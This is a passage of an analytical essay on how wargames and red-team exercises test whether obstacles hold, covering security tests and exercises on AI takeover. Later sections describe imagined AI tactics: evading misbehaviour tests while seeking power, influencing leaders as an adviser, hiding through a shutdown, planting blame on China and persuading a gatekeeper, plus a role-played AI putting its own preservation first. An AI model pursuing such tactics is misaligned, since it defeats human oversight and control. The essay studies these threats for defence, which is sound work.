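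The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found this behaviour coherent and mostly recognisable, but they thought the AI was too rational and too cautious. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything out of wounded pride. Wolfe suggests this was because the instructions rewarded caution and because such models tend towards reasonable, consensus-style answers, but the game couldn't separate the two causes.

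In other ways the AI was too capable. Its orders were always carried out smoothly, without the supply problems, corruption and garbled reports that hamper real armies. It also used options that didn't exist, such as declaring a "Scientific Safety Zone" under a maritime treaty that, as the Latvian attaché noticed, provides for no such thing. A human umpire needs to catch such moves, or players will worry about workarounds that no real opponent could use.

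The game had no human red team for comparison, and the reviewers judged the AI by whether its moves seemed plausible. That is a reasonable way to test imitation but a poor way to test a search for workarounds, because an effective move can seem implausible, as one did to Ugaki.

An AI player's behaviour can depend heavily on how the organisers set up the game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had leading models play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers, and they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected a similar result when they had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players avoided war, even after one country, Red, received extra tactical weapons. The game reached nuclear use only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

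League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They say they don't know which difference mattered. Still, one sentence in the adversary specification may have decided the outcome, which is a warning to anyone who uses a game to judge how dangerous an adversary is.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), one of several studies that compare AI players with people directly, gave six models the same briefings and choices that groups of students had received in four crisis games. Depending on the model, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time,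 and the models did hardly better than chance in the second round. The models' explanations emphasised stability and cooperation and contained little adversarial reasoning, though this finding relies on labelling by another AI model.

The closest parallel to Green's experiments is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared older models with human experts in a game about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. When a model wrote out a discussion among several players, the players barely interacted. If Green's groups were accurate because their members interacted, a model that writes all the parts itself may not get the same benefit.

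AI players can also be slow to adapt. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), they played a repeated game in which each side chooses whether to cooperate or betray the other. They did at least as well as the best standard strategies, but they adjusted more slowly than people did when the opponent's strategy changed halfway through. This is a weakness in a played adversary because its main advantage over a script is that it can respond.

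Newer models won't necessarily behave more like people. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) reports that the researchers could instruct OpenAI's o3 to approach ideal play, but had more trouble getting the newer GPT-5 to imitate a human beginner. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that models resemble people on average but become more predictable as they get more capable.

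In a search for workarounds, an AI player's differences from a person don't matter much and may even help, because the AI might think of things that people wouldn't. Predictability is a bigger problem. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened. They point out that running the same model a thousand times measures its habits precisely but doesn't correct them. If the same model plays both Red and Blue, the two sides are also likely to share blind spots, which brings back the problem that Schelling wanted a second player to solve. Organisers can reduce this overlap by using models from different developers or by having a person play one of the sides.

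## How do adversary-emulation exercises test whether an obstacle holds?

In an adversary-emulation exercise, a team member posing as a cleaner gives the guard's firm false references to see whether it issues a key. A wargame umpire can only guess whether the firm would spot the false references.

The result therefore doesn't depend on who argues better or on how plausible a senior officer finds the move. Ugaki could reduce the number of hits in Japan's Midway war game, but the guard can't deny that the tester has the key when the tester is holding it. People can still set conditions that make the attempt too easy or too hard, or disagree about what the result means.

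### How a modern exercise works

The method is most developed in computer security. Suppose a bank wants to know whether criminals could make fraudulent payments through its systems. The exercise starts with threat intelligence, which is information about who attacks similar banks and how. The organisers use it to choose a real group to imitate, such as a gang that has robbed similar banks, and write an adversary specification listing its goals, resources and usual methods. They set an objective that the attacking team can achieve without doing any damage, such as reaching the screen where an employee approves payments.

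Next, the bank and the team agree on rules of engagement. These set out which systems the team may touch, which methods it may not use and when it must stop. They also protect the testers legally. The attempt can take weeks or months. A few people at the bank know about it, but the staff who defend the systems usually don't, so the exercise tests their reactions too.

Afterwards, both sides review the attempt together. The attackers explain what they did, and the defenders check what their equipment recorded and why they did or didn't respond. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) describes this as a shared responsibility. The attackers have to demonstrate each weakness and describe the risk fairly, and the host has to work with them on a fix.

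The rules of engagement always exclude some routes. A bank can't let testers threaten an employee's family or break into a supplier that hasn't agreed to take part, but a real gang might do both. If a firm forbids testers from lying on job applications, the team won't try to get in by being hired as a cleaner. A report that the team failed to get in would then be true but misleading, because a real intruder could still try that route.

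If the team gets stuck, the organisers can help it past an obstacle, for example by giving it an ordinary employee's password. Testers call this a leg-up. It lets them estimate how likely an adversary is to pass a later obstacle once it has passed the earlier ones, which analysts of takeover scenarios usually have to guess. The estimate may be too low, because an adversary that could get the password unaided would probably be more skilled than a team that needed help.

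### ATT&CK and the tests that regulators require

To emulate a known opponent, a team needs a record of what that opponent does. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that attackers have used in real intrusions. It sorts the methods by the attacker's immediate goal, such as getting in or avoiding detection, and lists known groups that have used each one. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes adversary emulation as modelling a test on specific attackers who might target the organisation, guided by frameworks like ATT&CK.

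The catalogue gives attackers and defenders a shared vocabulary, and defenders can check which of its methods they would notice. Because its entries come from real attacks, it also discourages testers from inventing an opponent with impossible powers. But a defence that stops every method in the catalogue may still fail against a new one, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that people will underestimate whatever the catalogue leaves out.

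In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a common framework for running this kind of test on financial firms, using intelligence about real attackers. National authorities could choose whether to adopt it. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has made such tests compulsory for firms that the authorities select. These firms must test the live systems that support their critical functions, normally at least every three years. The detailed rules require at least 12 weeks of active attack, followed by a joint exercise between attackers and defenders. Some firms may use their own staff as attackers, but must hire outsiders for every third test.

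The detailed results are confidential, so they provide little public evidence of how often defences hold. Older military and nuclear exercises have left a better record.

### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997, the US Defense Department tested how well it could cope with an attack on its computer networks. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes the exercise using partly declassified documents. A red team from the National Security Agency played forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba trying to make the United States change its policies towards them. A blue team from several agencies had to recommend responses.

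The red team broke into Defense Department networks and seriously degraded the military's command and control using ordinary equipment and tools that anyone could find on the internet. According to SC Magazine's summary of a book by Fred Kaplan, the team got into the National Military Command Center on the first day, and many systems had very simple passwords or none. Keith Abernethy, who led the red team's targeting, said it had used only about 30% of what it could have.

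Only part of the exercise was a real attack. According to Security Magazine, the attack on the power grids and emergency phone systems of eight cities was a tabletop game that created events for the real intrusion into US Pacific Command's computers. Martelle goes further, writing that the team showed it could compromise civilian networks. If the magazine is right, the exercise is strong evidence that the military's defences didn't hold, but weak evidence that hackers could have blacked out eight cities.

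The exercise also revealed a problem with the response. A Marine general reported that it was hard to tell crimes from directed attacks, which made it hard to decide whether the military or law enforcement should act. Someone listing technical obstacles could easily have missed this.

A few months after the exercise, teenagers in California and a young man in Israel broke into military computers in an incident called Solar Sunrise. This weakens the objection that the NSA hackers were better than any likely opponent. According to slides from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the incident "confirmed" the exercise's findings, including the lack of an effective warning system. In December 1998, the Defense Department set up its first joint command for defending networks, a forerunner of today's Cyber Command.

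Much of the record is still secret. Some of the most vivid public claims, including the 30% figure, come from the red team's leaders, who have campaigned for the documents to be released as a warning.

### Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tested power plants with mock armed attacks since 1991, often enough for outsiders to calculate failure rates. The attackers try to reach, and pretend to destroy, enough safety equipment that its loss would damage the reactor core, while the plant's guards try to stop them. The attackers' numbers, weapons and tactics come from an official specification called the design basis threat.

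*The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) gives the test results up to 1998. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the industry's security. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reviews all 80 test reports from 1991 to 2001 and separates plants that had strengthened their defences for the test from those that hadn't. The latest figures are in the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which also covers fuel facilities.

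| Tests | Failures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Plants tested by 1998 | 27 of 57 (47%) | Lyman |
| Tests from 1991 to 2001, with the defences in the security plan | 19 of 35 (54%) | GAO |
| Tests from 1991 to 2001, with strengthened defences | 10 of 45 (22%) | GAO |
| Single exercises in 2025 | 2 of 33 (6%) | NRC |

GAO's figures add up to 29 failures in 80 tests, or 36%. Subtracting Lyman's figures would leave only two failures in the last 23 tests, so the two counts may be based on different definitions of failure.

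Plants that strengthened their defences failed less than half as often as the others. They had up to a year's notice and could return to normal afterwards, so the tests often measured temporary defences. The reports mentioned extra guards in only 11 cases, but an NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 tests had used them, with an average of 80% more guards than the security plan required. Some of the plants in the table's second row therefore probably had extra guards too, and the failure rate with normal defences may have been higher than 54%.

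The attackers were weak as well. Many were off-duty guards or plant managers with no training in attacking, and some stood to gain from losing. They usually carried rubber guns, so judges had to decide who had been hit, and in one exercise the judges couldn't tell when anyone had fired. The exercises therefore relied on the judges' guesswork, which a real attempt is supposed to remove.

The NRC also never let the attackers use all the abilities in its specification. The official in charge told GAO that doing so would have led to too many defeats and might have ended the programme. The fear was reasonable, since the NRC did shut the tests down in 1998, citing its budget, after some companies had complained about the cost. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* (1998), preparing for a test could cost a plant between $140,000 and $800,000. The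 NRC restored the programme after staff took their objections to the press.

The industry and the regulator rejected much of the criticism. The NRC wrote that the tests "were not pass-fail exams", because they were meant to find weaknesses and fix them. Industry officials told CBS News that without some warning to plants and some limits on realism, somebody might get shot. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2013), the industry's lobby group, quoted an official saying that plants had been secure even before the attacks of September 2001. Walters, who worked at the institute, wrote that the industry had spent $2 billion and added about 5,000 security officers since the attacks.

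Safety is a good reason for advance notice and fake weapons. Plants also need a second team of guards to protect the site during an exercise, but this doesn't explain why the team being tested should be larger than usual. The NRC may be right that the tests were meant for learning, but the defence still failed when the attackers reached their target. The spending shows effort, but only further tests could show whether it worked.

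Plants have done better in those tests. In 2005 Congress required one at each plant every three years, and special operations troops now help the NRC design the attacks. From 2018 to 2025, plants failed no more than two exercises in any year. However, the fall from 47% to 6% exaggerates the improvement, because the older figure counts plants that lost at least one of several attacks. One plant's security manager recalled that the NRC might run five or six scenarios. A plant with an independent 6% chance of losing each exercise would lose at least one of five about 27% of the time. But the NRC has increased the assumed size of the attacking force since 2001, which makes the recent results more impressive.

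An exercise can produce good results despite a flaw that is easy to overlook. In GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants*, auditors who watched three of the newer inspections reported that a leak about one planned attack may have helped the guards.

In April 2026 the NRC decided that, after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, it will only observe exercises that the plants run themselves. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) sets out the decision, which also anticipates moving away from NRC-supplied mock attackers. The NRC is also dropping labels such as "effective" and "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), arguing that plants know their own sites better, which makes the attacks more realistic, and that both sides learn more when nobody is trying to win.

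Lyman objects that plants will have too many chances to bias the test in their favour. David Orrik, who ran the original tests, called a similar plan "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford".

Groom may be right about training, since a plant's staff could know weak spots that outsiders would miss. But an attack is much weaker evidence that the defence holds if the defender plans it and nobody is trying to win. The security manager at the San Onofre plant, who praised the NRC's tests in 1998, compared his own drills to practice sessions and the NRC's visit to the big game, because the outsiders "brought a new set of eyes".

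### The Nth Country Experiment

An exercise can also test whether a lack of knowledge would stop someone. In 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, wanted to know whether a country without access to nuclear secrets could design a nuclear weapon. It gave the task to two young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and later added a third (National Security Archive, 2025). They could use only unclassified sources. The supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

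They completed a design at the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work. A senior weapons designer told them it would have produced an explosion about the size of the one at Hiroshima. Nobody built the weapon, so this judgement was never tested. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, two reviewers at the laboratory reported that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with the team's, but censors have removed most of the details.

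The physicists may not have been typical either. The same weapons designer doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, and said that these were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in the subject. A team standing in for an adversary also may not share its aims. The physicists chose the approach they found more scientifically interesting, while the reviewers thought a government might have wanted quicker results.

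Secrecy was also only one obstacle. A country would still have had to obtain the nuclear material, which the National Security Archive calls the most significant barrier, and then build and deliver the weapon. The experiment was strong evidence against relying on secrecy alone, but it didn't show that a whole weapons programme would succeed.

How much one success matters depends on what caused it. Take the earlier example of four obstacles, each of which an AI system has a 20% chance of passing. If an exercise shows that the system would certainly pass one of them, and the obstacles are independent, its chance of passing all four rises from 0.16% to 0.8%. But if all four test the same ability, passing one shows that the adversary is probably strong, and its chance of passing all four rises from 13% to 66%. The joint review can help distinguish these cases by establishing whether the team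 exploited an isolated mistake or used a skill that would work elsewhere.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack shows that the obstacle can be beaten, provided that the organisers didn't make the exercise unrealistically easy. If the attack fails, the exercise shows only that this team couldn't beat the obstacle under these rules in the time available.

Even many failed attempts don't prove that an obstacle holds. If each attempt had a 14% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). In practice, one team's attempts are rarely independent, since its members have similar training and tend to try similar things, so 20 failures are weaker evidence than this calculation implies. They also provide almost no evidence about methods the team didn't know or wasn't allowed to use.

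The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear inSecurity* describes mock attacks in which plants won 64 times and lost once. It acknowledges that the wins could be evidence of robust security, but notes that the owner of the plant that lost knew the date and time of the attack more than a month ahead.

A failed attack is better evidence that an obstacle holds when the team is at least as capable as the specified adversary and really wants to win. If the attack failed only because a guard happened to walk past, the next attacker may be luckier. The NRC can count an exercise as "indeterminate" when guards win by doing something that the plant's protective strategy didn't anticipate, because their success isn't evidence that the strategy works.

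### AI red-teaming

AI developers also use the term "red-teaming", often for attempts to make a model produce something it should refuse. Sinha and colleagues argue that this work neglects realistic threat models and adversary emulation. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on red-teaming in computer security. None of the AI papers reported a stage for agreeing the terms of the test or for scanning the system for weaknesses. None of the computer security papers described a team exploiting an AI component.

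Critics say that research on tricking chatbots into giving out forbidden information often ignores whether an attacker could find the same information with a web search. Such a test may precisely measure the strength of an obstacle that the adversary can bypass. Majumdar and colleagues similarly complain that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the software, people and organisations around it.

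Published papers may not reflect what companies do privately, so the review can't show how common the problem is inside AI developers. Some researchers also think AI differs too much from ordinary software for the older field's methods to fit. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care which part of a system is AI and will attack whichever part is weakest.

In a takeover scenario, the adversary is the software, which Sinha and colleagues compare to an insider threat such as a dishonest employee. There are no past takeovers from which to build a catalogue like ATT&CK, so a team can't copy a known opponent's methods. But some of the obstacles also have to stop human attackers, and teams can test those now. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends that teams from US intelligence agencies test the security of the infrastructure that AI developers use. A successful break-in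 would show that the obstacle can fail, but a failed attempt would be weaker evidence that the obstacle would stop an AI system already working inside the network with permission.

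## What have exercises and studies of AI takeover shown so far?

Researchers have studied AI takeover through desk studies, crisis exercises and role-playing games. These provide some evidence about how governments might respond to a rogue AI system, but much less about whether a takeover would succeed, because in most of them nobody was trying to make it succeed.

### Three routes to extinction

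In 2025, three researchers at RAND, a US research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Together with an engineer and a mathematician, he worked out how an AI system might try to kill everyone with nuclear weapons, with pathogens or by changing the climate. They considered whether it could succeed but left aside whether it would try.

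They concluded that even if an AI system could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Engineered pandemics were a plausible threat, but to kill everyone, the system would also have to reach the communities that cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but much more powerful greenhouse gases might leave none, if someone could make enough of them without being stopped.

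The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND report's verdicts, which are more cautious than a simple "no". The researchers could not rule out extinction by pathogens. They called the climate scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they found it unclear what AI would contribute. Despite the article's title, the study was not a wargame, because nobody played an opposing side.

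In the climate scenario, the researchers did look for a way around one obstacle. Carbon dioxide would not do the job, so they looked for something that would. They did less to find ways around other obstacles, such as the need to hide a vast industrial project from international monitors. Vermeer writes that an AI system would "somehow have to overcome major constraints", but does not say how well those constraints would hold. The researchers may have had a good reason to stop there, because a detailed public answer could help someone carry out the plan, which is a problem for any published study of this kind.

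According to the researchers, an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it

They believe an attempt would fail if any of these were missing. Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps by accident.

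A takeover would require less than extinction would. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If 4,000 were enough, an AI system would have to kill all but one person in two million to cause extinction. It might not have to kill anyone to take power. It would not need extinction as its objective, and it could keep people alive to run the power stations, so the first and last items on the list might not be necessary. But it would have to control people who could still resist.

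The Existential Risk Observatory makes a similar criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It points out that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects, citing the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and led the country to surrender.

The example is imperfect because the ratio leaves out the German army, which had already invaded. A takeover also has to last, and the Dutch regained their freedom five years later because other countries defeated Germany. But the Observatory is right that we can't learn from a study of extinction how hard it would be to take control. It adds that a system in control could cause extinction later, without having to hurry.

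The Observatory also complains that the researchers gave no reason why an AI system would limit itself to three methods. A reader commenting on the article replied that even a superhuman system would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should start by naming a strategy the researchers had missed. The study needed a branch for methods it hadn't listed, but knowing that a fourth method is possible isn't enough to estimate that branch's probability.

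A more specific weakness is that the researchers judged the three methods mostly one at a time. They concede that "a capable adversarial actor might choose to employ multiple methods together", in which case no single method would have to kill everyone. They doubt that nuclear weapons could cause extinction because they expect some people to survive, but that is a weaker reason for doubt if the adversary could use a second method against the survivors.

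Vermeer's practical advice does not depend on settling these arguments. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would make extinction harder for any adversary, human or AI, to cause, but they would not stop a takeover that relied on money and persuasion.

### Crises with a scripted opponent

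RAND has also run exercises in which the attack has already begun. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 participants, who played members of the committee that advises the US president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of whom took part in the last run. The other 33 participants were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

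In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the participants learn that AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

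The participants' decisions depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. Because they could hardly do both, they looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

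An AI system could exploit this dilemma by planting evidence against China and letting the two governments turn on each other. Robot Insurgency couldn't test that tactic, because the organisers had written the adversary's moves in advance.

The participants' own plans went unopposed for the same reason. In all four runs they wanted to counterattack, with ideas ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but nobody decided how the agents would respond. All four groups also made plans that relied on coordinating with companies and foreign governments. Smith and colleagues report that participants in one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the communications needed for this. An opposing player would have had a strong incentive to make the other three groups aware of the problem.

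Many participants thought an effective response to the agents might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about how hard a real AI system would be to stop, because in the script the agents had already spread across the world. The exercise left out how they escaped, how they obtained computing power, and how they would keep a factory supplied, so it assumed they had overcome the obstacles that people disagree about.

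Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to find gaps in the government's preparations, and it did that well. Participants wanted a faster way to identify an attacker, backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan written before the crisis. The organisers intend to run the scenario again with changes such as letting participants trace the attack quickly. Those runs could show whether quick tracing helps officials choose a response. To learn whether an AI system could defeat the tracing, the organisers would need to have someone try to defeat it.

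*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises that used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Between 15 and 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The adversaries are people, so the scenario is about misuse rather than takeover.

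In the second turn, the government at first has some leverage over FlowGPT's developer. Then a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone can download and run. That leverage no longer helps much, because the criminals can use the competitor's model instead.

The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold. They also had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT, so they had to depend on its developer's account of the risks. Both problems could also matter in a takeover. A system that needed a few more weeks to copy itself or gather money could gain that time while ministers argued about whether there was an emergency.

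Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) relays an Axios report that senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been rehearsing how the public and politicians might turn against them after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. The companies' opponents in these exercises are angry people, so the exercises address the aftermath of a disaster, not an AI system's ability to cause one.

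### A race without an AI player

Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing the game Intelligence Rising in 2018. It covers the years leading up to a possible crisis. Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. All four compete to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

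*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which each team chooses up to two policy actions per turn and decides how to divide its research effort, without knowing what the other teams have chosen. Research moves the teams along a "technology tree", which shows the advances that each new technology requires. A facilitator then works out the results, partly from scores for each team's budget and its hard, soft and cyber power. The players build the AI but no team plays it, so it can't look for a way round their precautions.

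The three lead facilitators drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In the games, companies tended to emphasise safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and players often deceived each other about keeping them. Races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, which is a problem for scenarios that assume a single dominant system.

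Gruetzemacher and colleagues also list the theft of AI models and research secrets among the most common events in the games. Human spies broke through the developer's security from outside and took the model. This matters for takeover scenarios because analysts often treat that security as an obstacle that an AI system must break through from the inside. A stolen system still wouldn't be free, since it would be on the thieves' computers, but they might watch it less carefully than its developer did.

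Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising is a lot for this field, but the lessons drawn from them rest on the memories of three people who helped develop the game. An independent specialist led them through a structured set of questions, which should have reduced the risk of each repeating a favourite story. The questions couldn't remove the influence of the game's design. The game starts with rival teams trying to build the same technology, so players are likely to race. Its designers also intended it to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks, and they describe it as primarily a teaching exercise.

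The players' use of force is more informative, because they could have chosen otherwise. But someone who starts a war in a game doesn't have to live with the consequences. The facilitators also noticed that even American players found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other, and an AI system is presumably harder to play.

### Games in which someone plays the AI

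The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, runs a tabletop exercise in which a participant plays the AI. It is based on *AI 2027*, the group's scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and reach superhuman ability by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI for an afternoon. About a dozen people took part, with roles including the US president, the president's chief of staff and a single representative of the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable every round.

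Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and got an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own preservation over doing what was right for humanity. Rolling dice prevents the organisers from choosing the goals that would make the most exciting game. But the AI's abilities follow the forecast in *AI 2027*, so the exercise can't test whether that forecast is right.

Adler points out that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than he could, so a human player may miss workarounds that it would find. A player can just as easily announce a plan that sounds brilliant but that no system could carry out. The only safeguard against this is the facilitator, who has never seen a superintelligence either.

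Two sessions of the exercise show how much the starting assumptions can matter. In one, the US government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected the real government to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the worried and competent one, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and less international influence, so it had little to offer a leading rival that didn't share its fears. It also had only about nine months before superintelligence arrived.

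One game of each version isn't enough to show that the starting assumptions decided the result. A bolder player might have got China a deal. But anyone who heard about only one of the two sessions could get a very misleading idea of how hard takeover is.

The AI's methods in the session it won are more useful than the score. The US companies had tested their systems mainly for flagrant misbehaviour. This AI wanted power, but its ethical constraints ruled out flagrant misbehaviour, so the tests worked as intended and found nothing wrong. The AI then gained influence as an adviser and used conflicts between people to advance its goals.

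This workaround depends on AI advisers being extremely persuasive and on nearly everyone in power using them. The game assumed that the advisers were this persuasive, and it made their widespread use likely because leaders without AI advice would fall behind. A real company could examine the obstacle without accepting either assumption by asking whether its own tests would detect a system that sought power while remaining polite.

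*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes another game based on *AI 2027*, played in Washington by AI researchers and current and former officials. The AI went rogue so openly that the players shut down all AI systems internationally and unplugged the servers. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a highly capable system was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and expand its power, perhaps by hacking, by manipulating people, or in some way they would never think of.

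The system escaped by exploiting a specific weakness in the shutdown, which took months to complete. The ending is much weaker evidence than the escape, because nobody played out how the hidden system would gain power while the world's AI servers were off and governments were looking for it. It would have needed computing power, money and help, and each attempt to get them could have exposed it. The players accepted that it would find "something", which is the opposite of the mistake analysts make when they assume an obstacle will hold.

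Yudkowsky's AI-box games tested only one obstacle to takeover, a person who has decided to keep an AI system confined. Yudkowsky played the AI and talked by text with a volunteer gatekeeper, who could win by refusing to let him out. He reported winning some games, including the first two in 2002, and losing others. The players agreed to keep the conversations private, so outsiders can't tell whether his winning arguments might work on a real guard or only in a game. At most, the results suggest that some determined people can be persuaded.

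### Comparing the results

The six projects differ most in who acted for the AI and who decided whether its plans worked.

| Exercise or study | Who or what represented the AI | Could it search for workarounds? | Who decided what worked? | Most useful for learning about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND extinction study | Three researchers | Yes, on paper, within three methods | The same researchers | Physical limits on killing everyone |
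| Robot Insurgency | A script | No | The organisers, in advance | Gaps in US crisis planning |
| European exercises | A script about criminals misusing AI | No | The organisers, in advance | Gaps in European crisis planning |
| Intelligence Rising | A technology the teams develop | No | A facilitator | Rivalry between states and companies |
| AI Futures Project exercise | A player | Yes | A facilitator, and in one game the players' shared judgement | Possible routes to power |
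| AI-box games | A player | Yes, through conversation | The gatekeeper | Whether a guard can be persuaded |

Several of the exercises consider whether people could stop the AI by switching it off. In Robot Insurgency, all four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, and private companies, some of them foreign, had built and deployed the machines. The players in Washington achieved a worldwide shutdown, but too slowly. In both cases, the difficulty was speed and coordination rather than the lack of an off switch. RAND's extinction researchers described a slower kind of shutdown, in which an AI system that killed most people would soon lose the infrastructure it runs on. That would not restrain a system that took power and kept its human workers.

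Cooperation between the United States and China also comes up repeatedly. All four Robot Insurgency groups considered it vital against a rogue AI and wanted the two governments to set up a private channel before any crisis. Players of Intelligence Rising found cooperation hard even without an emergency. In the AI Futures Project's sessions, the humans won when the United States was worried and led a pause, but they lost when China was the worried country and couldn't secure one. Anyone writing a scenario in which the two countries act together therefore needs to explain why they would agree in time.

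These similarities would be stronger evidence if the projects were more independent. Vermeer worked on both of RAND's 2025 projects, the European exercises borrowed RAND's method, and many participants came from the same small community of security officials, policy analysts and AI researchers, so the projects may share blind spots.

None of the projects compared a scripted AI with one controlled by a player in the same scenario, so their results can't show how much difference an active opponent makes. Robot Insurgency would be an easy exercise to test this with, since it takes two hours and about a dozen people. The organisers could have a player choose the AI's moves in half of the future runs, keep the script in the other half, and see which of the participants' plans worked in each.

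## How capable should the imagined AI be assumed to be?

Every takeover scenario assumes something about what the AI system can do. In one of the games based on *AI 2027*, the players agreed that a hidden system would find some way to win, without saying what it was. Someone who has just learned how easy it is to underestimate an adversary may be especially likely to make this kind of assumption. American intelligence had the same problem in 1976, when a panel set out to correct a real underestimate and ended up overestimating.

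### Team B

In 1964, US intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff's CIA history of these forecasts, explains that analysts thought a few hundred missiles would deter an attack and assumed the Soviets wanted nothing more.

By the mid-1970s, a board of outside advisers to the president suspected that the analysts were still too relaxed about the Soviet Union. George Bush, then head of the CIA, agreed to let three outside teams study the same secret data as the official analysts. Two examined missile accuracy and air defence. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims, and "Team B" usually refers to this team.

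Team B's members were chosen because they took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the official analysts did, according to the team's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976). They had twelve weeks for the work. In *Team B* (1986), Pipes recalls officials telling him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the official estimate.

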